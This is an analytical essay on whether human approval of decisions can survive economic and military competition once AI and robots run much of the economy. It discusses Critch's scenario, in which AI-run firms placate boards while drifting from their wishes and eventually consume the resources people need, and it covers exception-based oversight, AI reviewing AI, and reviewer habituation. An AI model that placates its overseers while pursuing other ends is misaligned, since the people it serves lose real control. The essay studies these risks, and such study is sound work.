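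| Aircraft: US certification | Months to years | Hundreds of deaths | Passengers and crew | Partly; each regulator chooses how much to delegate | Passed largely to Boeing, cut back, then partly restored |

The time available for a decision explains the differences better than the danger of an error does, since errors can kill people in all five cases. Nobody can approve a decision that has to take effect in a tenth of a second, but people kept a role in every case that allowed them at least minutes. Where there was time, a legal requirement on everyone selling in the same market seems to have helped sign-off last. Stock exchanges fit this too, since floor trading shrank after the law stopped protecting it.

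Aircraft certification shows that sign-off can remain a legal requirement and still lose much of its value. Employment by the manufacturer can't fully explain this loss, because Qualified Persons often work for the company whose medicine they certify. They have the advantage of checking each batch against a fixed specification, whereas Boeing's staff had to judge a new system whose dangers nobody had fully worked out. Decisions about factories and new robot designs usually allow days or months, so sign-off on them is more likely to weaken in this way than to fail because events move too fast for people.

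Five cases from four fields are weak evidence for these conclusions. They are well known partly because something went wrong or because the rule is unusual, so they aren't a fair sample of approvals. The fastest case, the power line, involves no commercial race, and both cases in which human control clearly lasted have strong laws behind them, so the table can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of law. A better test would be a field where rivals had time to seek human approval and kept doing so without a common rule requiring it. Patriot after 2003 comes closest, but it is a single weapon that one army changed after it killed people on its own side.

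## When one competitor's choice forces the others to follow

EU law requires a person to certify every batch of medicine, whoever makes it, so no company loses sales to a rival that skips the check. Several writers expect human approval to disappear where rivals can skip it. They argue that a firm or country that made its machines wait for people would lose business to others that didn't, until it gave up the approvals or no longer mattered. They mostly argue this through stories, which don't establish how large the disadvantage would be.

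### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies adopting software that recommends business decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely placate them, and the companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

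Critch retells the story with different details to show that the details hardly affect the outcome. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries ask for less to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules or lose importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the distracted one catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than one person's.

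In the online discussion of the post, Critch described how sign-off would end. At first, the program that runs a company regularly checks with the board that it is doing what the board wants. The board comes to blame this "slow and bureaucratic check-in process" for the company's losses to its rivals, and tells the program to act without checking in. The program may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to negotiate an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

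*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the story with more familiar technology. In its version, a steelmaker's purchasing program sends requests for iron ore to hundreds of suppliers. Automated suppliers answer in seconds, while the others need hours or days to check their stock and consult managers, and within months the steelmaker buys only from the automated ones. A chief executive insists on human approval for major decisions, and her shareholders revolt when rivals close deals in minutes that take her company hours. Countries that require human oversight lose companies to countries that offer tax breaks. Treaties to slow automation fail because any country that cheats gains an advantage.

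The ore purchase is a weak example of how human approval slows a business, because a steelworks can keep ore in stock and a supplier's manager can approve a price list beforehand. The chief executive has a more serious problem if she and her rivals are bidding for something only one of them can have.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, and possibly make them uncompetitive. This is partly because oversight is slow, but they also expect AI to make better decisions about investment and supplies. If it does, a person who sometimes overruled the AI could cost the firm money even if approval took no time. The board would then have little reason to keep human approval just to catch errors, though it would still have a reason if it wanted a say in the company's purpose.

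Binder makes a similar argument about places that refuse robots altogether. If one American state bans them through regulation, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. If the United States refuses them and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation to do so would never fade, and Binder concludes that "someone would say yes." A country that welcomed robots but spent a week approving each investment would fall behind much more slowly, and its rival would be only 7.5 percent larger after ten years.

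These accounts agree partly because Grey and Segerie adapted their story from Critch's. None of the four works measures how much business a firm loses by asking for human approval first.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, challenged Critch in the same discussion. He asked why shareholders would lose out if each company's program served them. Such a company would also be fully automated, trade at machine speed and invest as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would push it to produce and save heavily, but its owners could still decide how to use the proceeds. If a program keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board wants, Christiano considers it clearly badly built. He would fix the program, whereas Critch would put more effort into helping companies and countries reach agreements.

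Christiano also argued that serving people would slow growth very little. He estimated that if one group saves 95 percent of its income while everyone else saves 99 percent, that group's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only about a third.) An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in a little over 13 years.

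Delaying every investment for approval slows growth about as much as consuming an extra share of output equal to the growth rate times the delay. When growth is 67 percent a year, a one-week delay slows it as much as consuming an extra 1.3 percent of output. At that rate, Christiano's four-percentage-point difference in saving corresponds to a delay of about three weeks.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried about the early years, when companies and countries interested only in growth might quickly overtake the rest. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, and a group inside one of them starts to care only about efficiency. That country becomes more productive, and by the time its rival feels threatened, the group is too powerful to restrain. The rival then copies the group's methods. These steps add up, but each is too small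 to make the leaders meet and agree on limits.

Christiano asked why the efficient group would pull ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared goals might cooperate better with each other, even across borders. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money and shrink. They didn't settle the point. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. That is a personal judgement, and the exchange includes no method for calculating it.

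Christiano's argument is a better case that owners' interests will be protected than that people will keep approving decisions. His well-run company is as automated as its rivals, and its program serves shareholders without waiting for them to approve each decision. A neighbour who breathes the factory's exhaust may own no shares in it, and serving the owners perfectly would not require that neighbour's consent. Christiano and Critch disagree about whether people can safely stop approving decisions, but both expect competition to hurt a firm that has to check with people every day before it can act.

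Another participant suggested that much depends on how long a check-in takes. If one team could do it in a couple of days, the boards in Critch's story would have little reason to stop checking in. In an economy that doubled every year, if check-ins added two days to every investment, a rival that skipped them would be about 2 percent larger after ten years. The check-ins would hurt far more if each one held up thousands of small deals.

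### The business case for keeping control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because it is profitable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

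Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise was due to shut down in 2025 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these results. But four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and losing its licence was a major reason Cruise fell behind, so the example is better evidence that markets and regulators together reward safety than that markets alone do. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and neglected the harm, which is much harder to trace to a particular product than a car crash is.

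Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect that a system in which a person must approve every AI action will usually end in rubber-stamping or lose to a less safe competitor. They are therefore close to Critch on the narrow question of whether people could approve everything and stay competitive. They favour audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs instead of case-by-case approval.

Narayanan has since argued for keeping people involved because they can be held accountable. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he divides jobs such as software engineering into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. He says AI has compressed the middle part, while people still choose the problem and answer for what they deliver. Mounk objects that companies built around AI from the start might not need a person to blame. The objection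 is fairly strong for a new robot manufacturer, which would have no existing approval committees to remove. But the law could still require a named person to be responsible, as it does for medicines.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against extraordinary government restrictions on AI. They fear these would keep expanding, for example to government approval of each new model, and they would prefer to strengthen society's defences through ordinary lawmaking. They concede that the US government is bad at ordinary lawmaking, which weakens the alternative they recommend.

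Their confidence has limits. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Earlier, in remarks published by O'Reilly, he had said that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI could develop toward helping people work together instead of replacing them, and that economic incentives partly explain why research now leans toward replacement. In October 2026, then, Narayanan was treating human involvement less as something the market would supply and more as something people would have to work for.

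### When a review is worth the delay

How well the business case holds up depends on growth, because the same delay costs more in a faster economy. A decision-maker who considers only their own gains and losses should keep a review if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the review stops a bad decision that would otherwise go ahead, *H* is the loss the decision-maker would bear, and *C* is the cost of the delay. For a finished plant worth *V* that stands idle for *d* years in an economy growing at rate *g*, the cost is *V*(1 − exp(−*gd*)), or roughly *V* × *g* × *d* when the delay is short.

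At 67 percent growth a year, a week's delay to a $1 billion plant costs about $13 million. If a bad decision would destroy the whole plant, a week-long review is worth the delay when it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 1.3 percentage points. The table gives this break-even figure for other delays and growth rates, leaving out the reviewers' pay.

| Delay to a finished plant | Capital earning 5% a year | Economy growing 67% a year | Economy doubling every ten days |
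|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.01% | 0.2% | 7% |
| One week | 0.1% | 1.3% | 38% |
| Three months | 1.2% | 15% | nearly 100% |
| One year | 5% | 49% | nearly 100% |

At today's returns, a week's review is worthwhile even if it saves only one plant in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of economy in mind, and their optimism about it seems reasonable. At 67 percent growth, the review has to save one plant in 77, which is a lot to expect from a routine inspection. In an economy that doubled every ten days, a firm would let most plants start without a week's review and accept the losses.

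These figures are for finished plants. A review before construction ties up far less capital, so it could be worth keeping even if it rarely found anything. Competitors should therefore be under much more pressure to drop the final inspection before a plant starts up than to drop the review of its plans.

The result changes when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose an accident would destroy the $1 billion plant and do $9 billion of damage to the town beside it, and a week's review would eliminate a 0.5 percent chance of such an accident. Counting everyone's losses, the review is worth $50 million, almost four times what the delay costs. An owner who counts only the plant values the review at $5 million, less than the delay costs, and would skip it even without competitors.

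If courts made the owner pay for a fifth of the damage to the town, the review would be worth $14 million to the owner, just enough to justify keeping it. But a company that had lost its only plant might have nothing left to pay with. Governments can require insurance for this reason, and an insurer that would have to pay $9 billion would probably insist on the review. The fine that xAI risked for its turbines in Southaven, about 0.2 percent of its investment there, was far too small to create such an incentive.

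Decision-makers can also misjudge *p*. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing far more than it had saved by adapting an old design. Boeing therefore had good financial reasons to want a thorough review, but its managers didn't act as if they thought a disaster was likely.

### A game between two firms

Competition can lead firms to drop a review that would pay for itself if they had no competitors. Suppose two firms are each about to open a $1 billion plant. A week's review would cost each firm $13 million in delay but avert an expected loss of $15 million, so either firm would keep the review if it were alone. Now suppose that a firm that opens a week before its rival also takes $10 million in profit from the rival by winning some of its orders. The table shows each firm's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both keeping the review.

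| | Firm B keeps the review | Firm B drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the review** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: +8 |
| **Firm A drops the review** | A: +8, B: −10 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B keeps the review, A gains $8 million by dropping it: $13 million from the earlier start and $10 million in orders, minus $15 million in expected losses. If B drops the review, A loses $10 million by keeping it but only $2 million by dropping it too. Each company therefore does better by dropping the review, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the review and end up $2 million worse off than if both had kept it.

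Competition makes the firms drop a worthwhile review only if the review averts between $13 million and $23 million in losses. If it averted less, each firm would drop it even without a rival. If it averted more, each would keep it whatever the other did, because the orders gained by dropping it wouldn't make up for the accidents. How often competition removes a worthwhile review depends on how much business a short lead can take from a rival. A robot factory that opens a week late may lose almost nothing if customers have ordered months ahead.

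Firms that compete repeatedly can sometimes both keep their reviews. Firm A might keep its review as long as Firm B does, and drop it permanently once B drops its own. By dropping its review first, B would gain $8 million per plant in the first year and then lose $2 million per plant in every later year. If the number of new plants grew as fast as the economy, each later year would matter equally after discounting, so dropping the review would not be worthwhile if B expected the rivalry to last more than four years beyond the first. This works only if A can tell that B has dropped its review. A can see a plant open early, but it can't easily see whether anyone at B read the safety report.

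Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a related game in which firms replace workers with AI. A firm that lays off workers keeps all the savings on wages, but those workers then buy less from every firm, so in a market with *N* firms it bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales. With the paper's illustrative numbers, when there are very many firms, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits. With two firms, the same formula gives one and a half times as many.

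Voluntary agreements fail in the model because each firm profits from breaking them, though the firms decide only once and so can't punish one that cheats. Of the policies the paper examines, only a tax on automation equal to the loss it causes other firms fully corrects the problem. The model concerns lost sales rather than lost approvals, and factories that sold mainly to other factories would depend less on workers' spending. But the same kind of tax could protect the town in the earlier example. A $45 million charge for opening without a review, equal to the town's expected loss, would give the owner ample reason to wait a week. To set that charge, however, the government would have to know the 0.5 percent chance in advance, and the purpose of the review was to find out how dangerous the plant is.

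### Firms under one law, and states under none

A government can keep the two firms from dropping the review by requiring it of both. Each is then $2 million better off than if both had dropped it, so they might welcome the law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut safety have been common in industries such as steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and that they ended once regulation made companies bear the costs. Grey and Segerie similarly explain that drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely skimp on safety, because a company that does so risks having its drug refused, paying enormous damages and losing the trust of doctors.

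A law can also stop protecting the slower competitor. When this happened to the New York Stock Exchange, it lost most of its share of trading in the stocks it lists. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated companies to use their growing wealth to bring about such changes in the law. A rule that delays each factory by a week would attract less lobbying than one that delays it by two years, so a quick approval requirement might also stay in force longer.

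No government can impose a rule on rival countries, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because a country that neglects safety suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, where fear of accidents held the industry back in many countries and no race developed. Nuclear weapons did set off a race, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

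That exclusion leaves out the hardest case. Binder expects some country to accept the robots because it would become vastly richer, but he also writes that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. A government can turn a civilian steel plant or robot factory to military production, so a country that approved civilian factories slowly would also fall behind in what it could build for a war. In the game, the orders that a faster firm takes from its rival would then correspond to military advantage, which a government may value far more than money.

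An industry could also leave a strict country within a few years by building its next plants elsewhere. A finished steelworks can't relocate, but in an economy that doubled every year, half of all capacity would be less than a year old. The strict country would still have some power over companies that wanted to sell there, as the EU has over foreign medicine factories, but that power would shrink as its share of the world's customers fell.

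The pressure to follow would depend on how long approvals take. A government could probably accept the small gap that one-week approvals would open over a decade, since countries already live beside neighbours many times their size. A defence ministry would notice if three-month approvals let a rival grow more than twice as large. A government could speed up approvals only for weapons factories and their suppliers, but it would then have to resist classifying every factory as essential to defence.

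In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign of governments accepting more danger at home so that their AI industries could win abroad. There are now some signs of this. The US Justice Department cited national security when it tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines, and the Transportation Secretary wants faster aircraft certification to stay ahead of Europe and China. Neither effort has abolished an approval requirement, but both used competition as an argument for giving residents or regulators less time or power.

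Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion between Critch and Christiano, expected the most powerful governments to stop such a race before it became fatal. Only a few governments could force a slowdown, so they could negotiate one, and their own leaders would die if they failed. He compared this to nuclear powers avoiding destroying each other. The comparison is more reassuring about sudden catastrophe than about governments weakening approvals a little each year, because no single step would frighten a leader into negotiating.

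### Restraint by Anthropic and between the United States and China

Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable AI models, slowed itself down without a law requiring it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

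The AI Futures Project's model in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals don't have to wait.

The announcement is evidence against the strongest version of Critch's argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But it is only days old, and is little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep waiting if a rival took its customers. The small estimated effect is also what Critch would expect, because one company's restraint leaves the overall pace almost unchanged.

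The 14-day wait is more like a sign-off because it will recur with every new frontier model. If one arrived every four months, the wait would take up about an eighth of the time between models. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, much as a manufacturer can keep building its old design until people approve the new one. Anthropic therefore loses only two weeks of the new model's improvement over the old one.

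The United States and China have so far only talked about controlling AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

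US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. It is also unclear how much involvement this would require, since even a Patriot operator with one minute to approve a launch was involved in the decision.

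Neither country has had to give anything up for these statements yet, so they are weak evidence that either would accept a delay its rival refused. They also don't mention factories, purchases or designs. Part of an agreement on those would be easier to check than one on military software, because governments can count new factories in satellite images. The images can't show whether anyone examined the plans before construction began, so two governments that distrusted each other would find it easier to agree on how many factories each could build than on who had to approve them.

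## Ways to keep people in charge without approving every decision

Competition puts the most pressure on approvals that hold up every decision. People can avoid much of that delay by setting targets or limits instead of reviewing each case. Amazon's managers set targets for the software that does the company's buying, and brokers set automatic limits on orders. People could also approve a range of future changes at once, examine only unusual cases or a sample, have AI do the checking, or make all competitors wait equally long. Regulators, software companies and stock exchanges have tried versions of these last four methods.

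### Medical devices that can change without a new application

A manufacturer that significantly changes the software in a medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days of review. A manufacturer that made four such changes in a year could therefore have an application under review for 360 days of that year.

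A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and once the FDA has approved both, it can make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
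- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- the effects of the changes, including their benefits and risks

The methods must include the test results a change has to achieve, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers used such a plan to update Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to reach the targets set for the original for the share of sick patients it identified and the share of other patients it correctly cleared. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training. They also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

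The fixed targets matter because a comparison with the previous version usually allows a small drop in accuracy. If each update could be two percentage points less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points without failing a test. Fibresolve's original targets prevent such a decline in overall accuracy, but not necessarily in accuracy for a small group of patients.

Few manufacturers used these plans at first. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so the count is weak evidence of how popular the plans will become.

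A company that makes gearboxes for robots could use the same method. People might approve any housing between four and eight millimetres thick, provided it survived a set number of hours under load. The company could then make hundreds of small changes without waiting, and would need new approval only for changes outside the plan, such as a different alloy.

However, the manufacturer still does its own testing, as Boeing did. A numerical target leaves it less room for a convenient judgement than Boeing had in deciding whether MCAS was a new function, but the target protects people only from faults that someone chose to measure.

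### Sending only the exceptions to a person

Many AI agents already sort their own actions by risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents carry out routine, reversible actions without asking and log them. Before a medium-risk action, the agent notifies the user and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. Only costly, risky or irreversible actions wait for approval. The chance to cancel a medium-risk action isn't the same as approval, because the action goes ahead even if the user is away and misses the notice.

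Suppose people approve all 100 decisions a firm makes each day, then switch to reviewing only 1 percent of them. Their workload falls from 100 decisions a day to one. If the number of decisions doubles every year, their workload returns to 100 a day in the seventh year.

| Years after the switch | Decisions per day | Cases for people at 1 percent | Share that would keep it at one case a day |
|---|---|---|---|
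| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 0.125% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.03% |
| 7 | 12,800 | 128 | 0.008% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1,024 | 0.001% |

To keep the workload constant, the firm would have to halve the share of decisions that people review every year. In an economy that doubled every ten days, the workload would be back to its original level only 66 days after the switch to 1 percent.

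The arrangement also depends on how accurately the program picks the exceptions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this accuracy critical, since flagging too many decisions overwhelms people with harmless cases and flagging too few lets dangerous actions through. Even if the program's accuracy stays constant, it misses more dangerous decisions as the economy grows. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerous and the program catches 95 percent of those, a firm making 100 decisions a day misses one dangerous decision every 200 days. At 12,800 decisions a day, it misses about two every three days.

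A random sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. If people examine 3,000 decisions chosen at random and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous, whether the firm made 100,000 decisions or 100 million. At ten minutes each, the sample takes one person about three months. People also choose how many cases to sample, so they can keep reviewers' utilisation well below the level at which the queue formula predicts long waits.

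But a sample can't stop a particular bad decision, because the decision has usually taken effect before anyone looks at it. Sampling also doesn't help much with rare disasters. People would have to examine three million decisions to show that fewer than one in a million is dangerous. Samples work better for checking the program that picks the exceptions. If people regularly examine some of the decisions it let through, they can find what it misses and correct the program.

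### What people do with AI's work

AI could prepare each case for a person to approve, or it could do the whole review. If a person still signs off, much depends on how carefully they review each case after the first few weeks.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, and people who became more lenient tended to cut their comments the most.

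Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward everyone. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because AI-written changes spent longer in the queue. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified, because the AI programmers received updates during 2025 and may have written better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't say how many faults the reviewers missed. The reviewers still withhold approval most of the time, so they aren't rubber-stamping, but the trend is in that direction.

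Permission requests from AI agents seem to get less attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that user approval contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 cases, the request didn't show what the action would do. For instance, a user might see a familiar command to run a script but not the script's contents. Because the sample includes only problems, it can't be used to estimate how often such approvals go wrong.

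Software workers describe the same habit in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. A company would be misreading those clicks if it counted them as growing trust in its agents.

### When AI checks AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Suppose an AI engineer makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its designs, and an AI reviewer overlooks 5 percent of mistakes. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, one design in 2,000 passes review with a serious mistake.

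Now suppose both systems learned from handbooks that overstate the strength of a certain weld in cold weather, and that half of the engineer's mistakes come from shared errors like this. The reviewer misses all of those mistakes because it learned the same errors. About one design in 190 then gets through with a mistake, more than ten times as many as before. A person who relied on the reviewer's summary would approve those designs too.

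Using another company's model to check an AI's work helps only if that model learned from different material or reasons differently. A physical test is more independent, because a machine that bends a weld in a freezer until it breaks measures the weld's strength in the cold regardless of what either model predicted. Physical tests take time and cost money, but robots could run many of them at once, and the results would give a human approver evidence beyond one AI's review of another's work.

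### The point at which sign-off becomes rubber-stamping

An approval has become a rubber stamp when the decision no longer depends on the case. This can be tested by checking whether the engineer rejects bad designs more often than good ones. A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because if 99 percent of designs are sound, a careful engineer should approve about 99 percent of them.

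A firm can test whether its approvers still catch mistakes by planting faults in some of the designs they review. Airport scanners already do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. If an approver rejected 60 percent of the designs with planted faults and 2 percent of the sound ones, the review would still be catching faults. If the approver rejected 2 percent of both, rejecting designs at random would work just as well, and the approver would serve only as someone to blame.

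In many US states, a lender that wanted to repossess a home had to give the court a sworn statement from someone who had checked the loan records. Repossessions rose sharply after the financial crisis, and an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 such documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours, without checking them properly. Several large lenders had to suspend repossessions around 2010 when this practice, known as robo-signing, became public.

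The law still required a signature, and no lender had asked to abolish it, but the number of cases grew beyond what anyone could read. In a robot-built economy, a firm under pressure from faster rivals could likewise let the number of approvals grow beyond what its reviewers could read. That would draw much less attention than campaigning against the approval requirement.

### Delays that reduce the reward for speed

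Firms have less reason to skip human approval if acting early gains them little. A few stock exchanges have tried to reduce this advantage. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. According to the court opinion in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), this often gives IEX enough time to update an old price before a fast trader can exploit it.

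The delay works because some price updates are exempt from it. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, point out that IEX immediately updates certain offers whose prices follow the market. Without this exemption, if two traders were racing to accept the same outdated offer and the exchange delayed both by 350 microseconds, the one who was ahead would still win.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested whether delays reduce spending on speed, using 56 students in Toronto. In each round, three students raced to accept an outdated offer from a computer before the computer withdrew it, and they could spend money beforehand to become faster. Without a delay, they spent 75 percent of what they had. Delaying everyone equally made no difference. Delaying the students but not the computer's withdrawals reduced spending on speed by only about a fifth.

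In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2019) found that trading costs on the real market fell on average after IEX became a full exchange and its delay began to affect the wider market. The effect on how accurately prices reflected new information was mixed. IEX handled only about 2 percent of trading, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if every exchange added a delay.

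Batch auctions address the race for speed more directly. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. All trades in a batch would take place at one price, so traders would have to compete by offering a better price. Being ten microseconds faster than a rival would then matter only if news arrived just before the deadline, about 0.01 percent of the time. In a laboratory market, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) found that batch auctions reduced spending on speed and the cost of trading.

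The Taiwan Stock Exchange did the opposite in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea. Dealers' losses to traders with newer information rose by 36 percent and the overall cost of trading by 5 percent, although trading volume increased. The pandemic began at about the same time, and the comparison with Korea can only partly correct for that. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and concluded that costs fell. Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-frequency traders, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but the disagreement shows how much the result depends on the comparison market.

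Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so Taiwan's exchange had a reason to switch even if it cost investors money. The Taiwan Monthly's *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021) lists a rise of nearly 50 percent in the number of orders among the change's remarkable results. Aquis, a European exchange, dropped a restriction for a similar reason. From 2016 it barred firms trading with their own money from accepting other people's offers. Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that the ban narrowed spreads by 11 percent, but Aquis later lifted it because there was too little trading and orders took too long to fill.

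These exchanges dropped their restrictions though no law required it, which supports Critch's view of competition more than Narayanan and Kapoor's. IEX has kept its delay and is expanding. When it proposed an options exchange with a similar delay, Citadel Securities went to court to stop it and lost in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). A slower competitor can evidently survive, although the only one that has so far is small.

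### A common timetable for factories

An equal delay would do more for factories than it does for traders. If every firm had to wait a month before each investment, all of them would grow more slowly, but none could pull ahead by skipping the wait. But the firm that applied first would still get the best ore deposit. To remove that advantage, a government could collect applications for land, minerals and grid connections and decide on them together once a month. Firms would then compete on price, pollution or what they offered the neighbours, rather than on who applied first.

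Governments already allocate some scarce resources in batches. They auction radio frequencies and offshore wind sites in rounds, and in 2023 the US energy regulator told grid operators to study new power plants' applications in groups rather than one by one.

Monthly rounds would cause the same kind of wait as the car company's weekly meeting. The average application would wait half a month before anyone considered it. If resources stood idle for that time, a rival without rounds would overtake an economy that otherwise doubled every 12.4 months, and would be about 17 percent larger after ten years. Firms could avoid much of this loss by applying before they were ready to build.

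A national government can make every firm on its territory follow the timetable, but nobody has that power over countries. A country or bloc with a large market could refuse goods from factories that had ignored the timetable, as the EU refuses uncertified medicines. A country that controlled an essential machine could also ship it only to buyers that kept to the timetable. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a buyer would then have a strong reason to develop its own machine, and an economy that could design and build new machines quickly would be well placed to do so.

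A treaty with fixed starting dates would be easier to check than one that required human approval, because satellites can show when digging began. But satellites would not detect new production lines installed inside existing buildings, and a country that secretly skipped the wait on every investment would steadily pull ahead of its rivals.

### Directing projects through plans and budgets

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can direct very large automated projects without following each step. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he proposes that several AI systems draw up competing plans while others look for faults. People choose a plan, and specialised systems then carry out limited tasks, each with its own budget and authority. Separate monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan.

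Suppose a city wants 50 factories. The council might choose a plan that sets the sites, a $5 billion budget and a limit on the factories' water use. Purchasing and building programs would then make millions of decisions within those limits without waiting for the council. The council could take a month to choose a plan without leaving anything idle, as long as it decided before the previous plan ran out.

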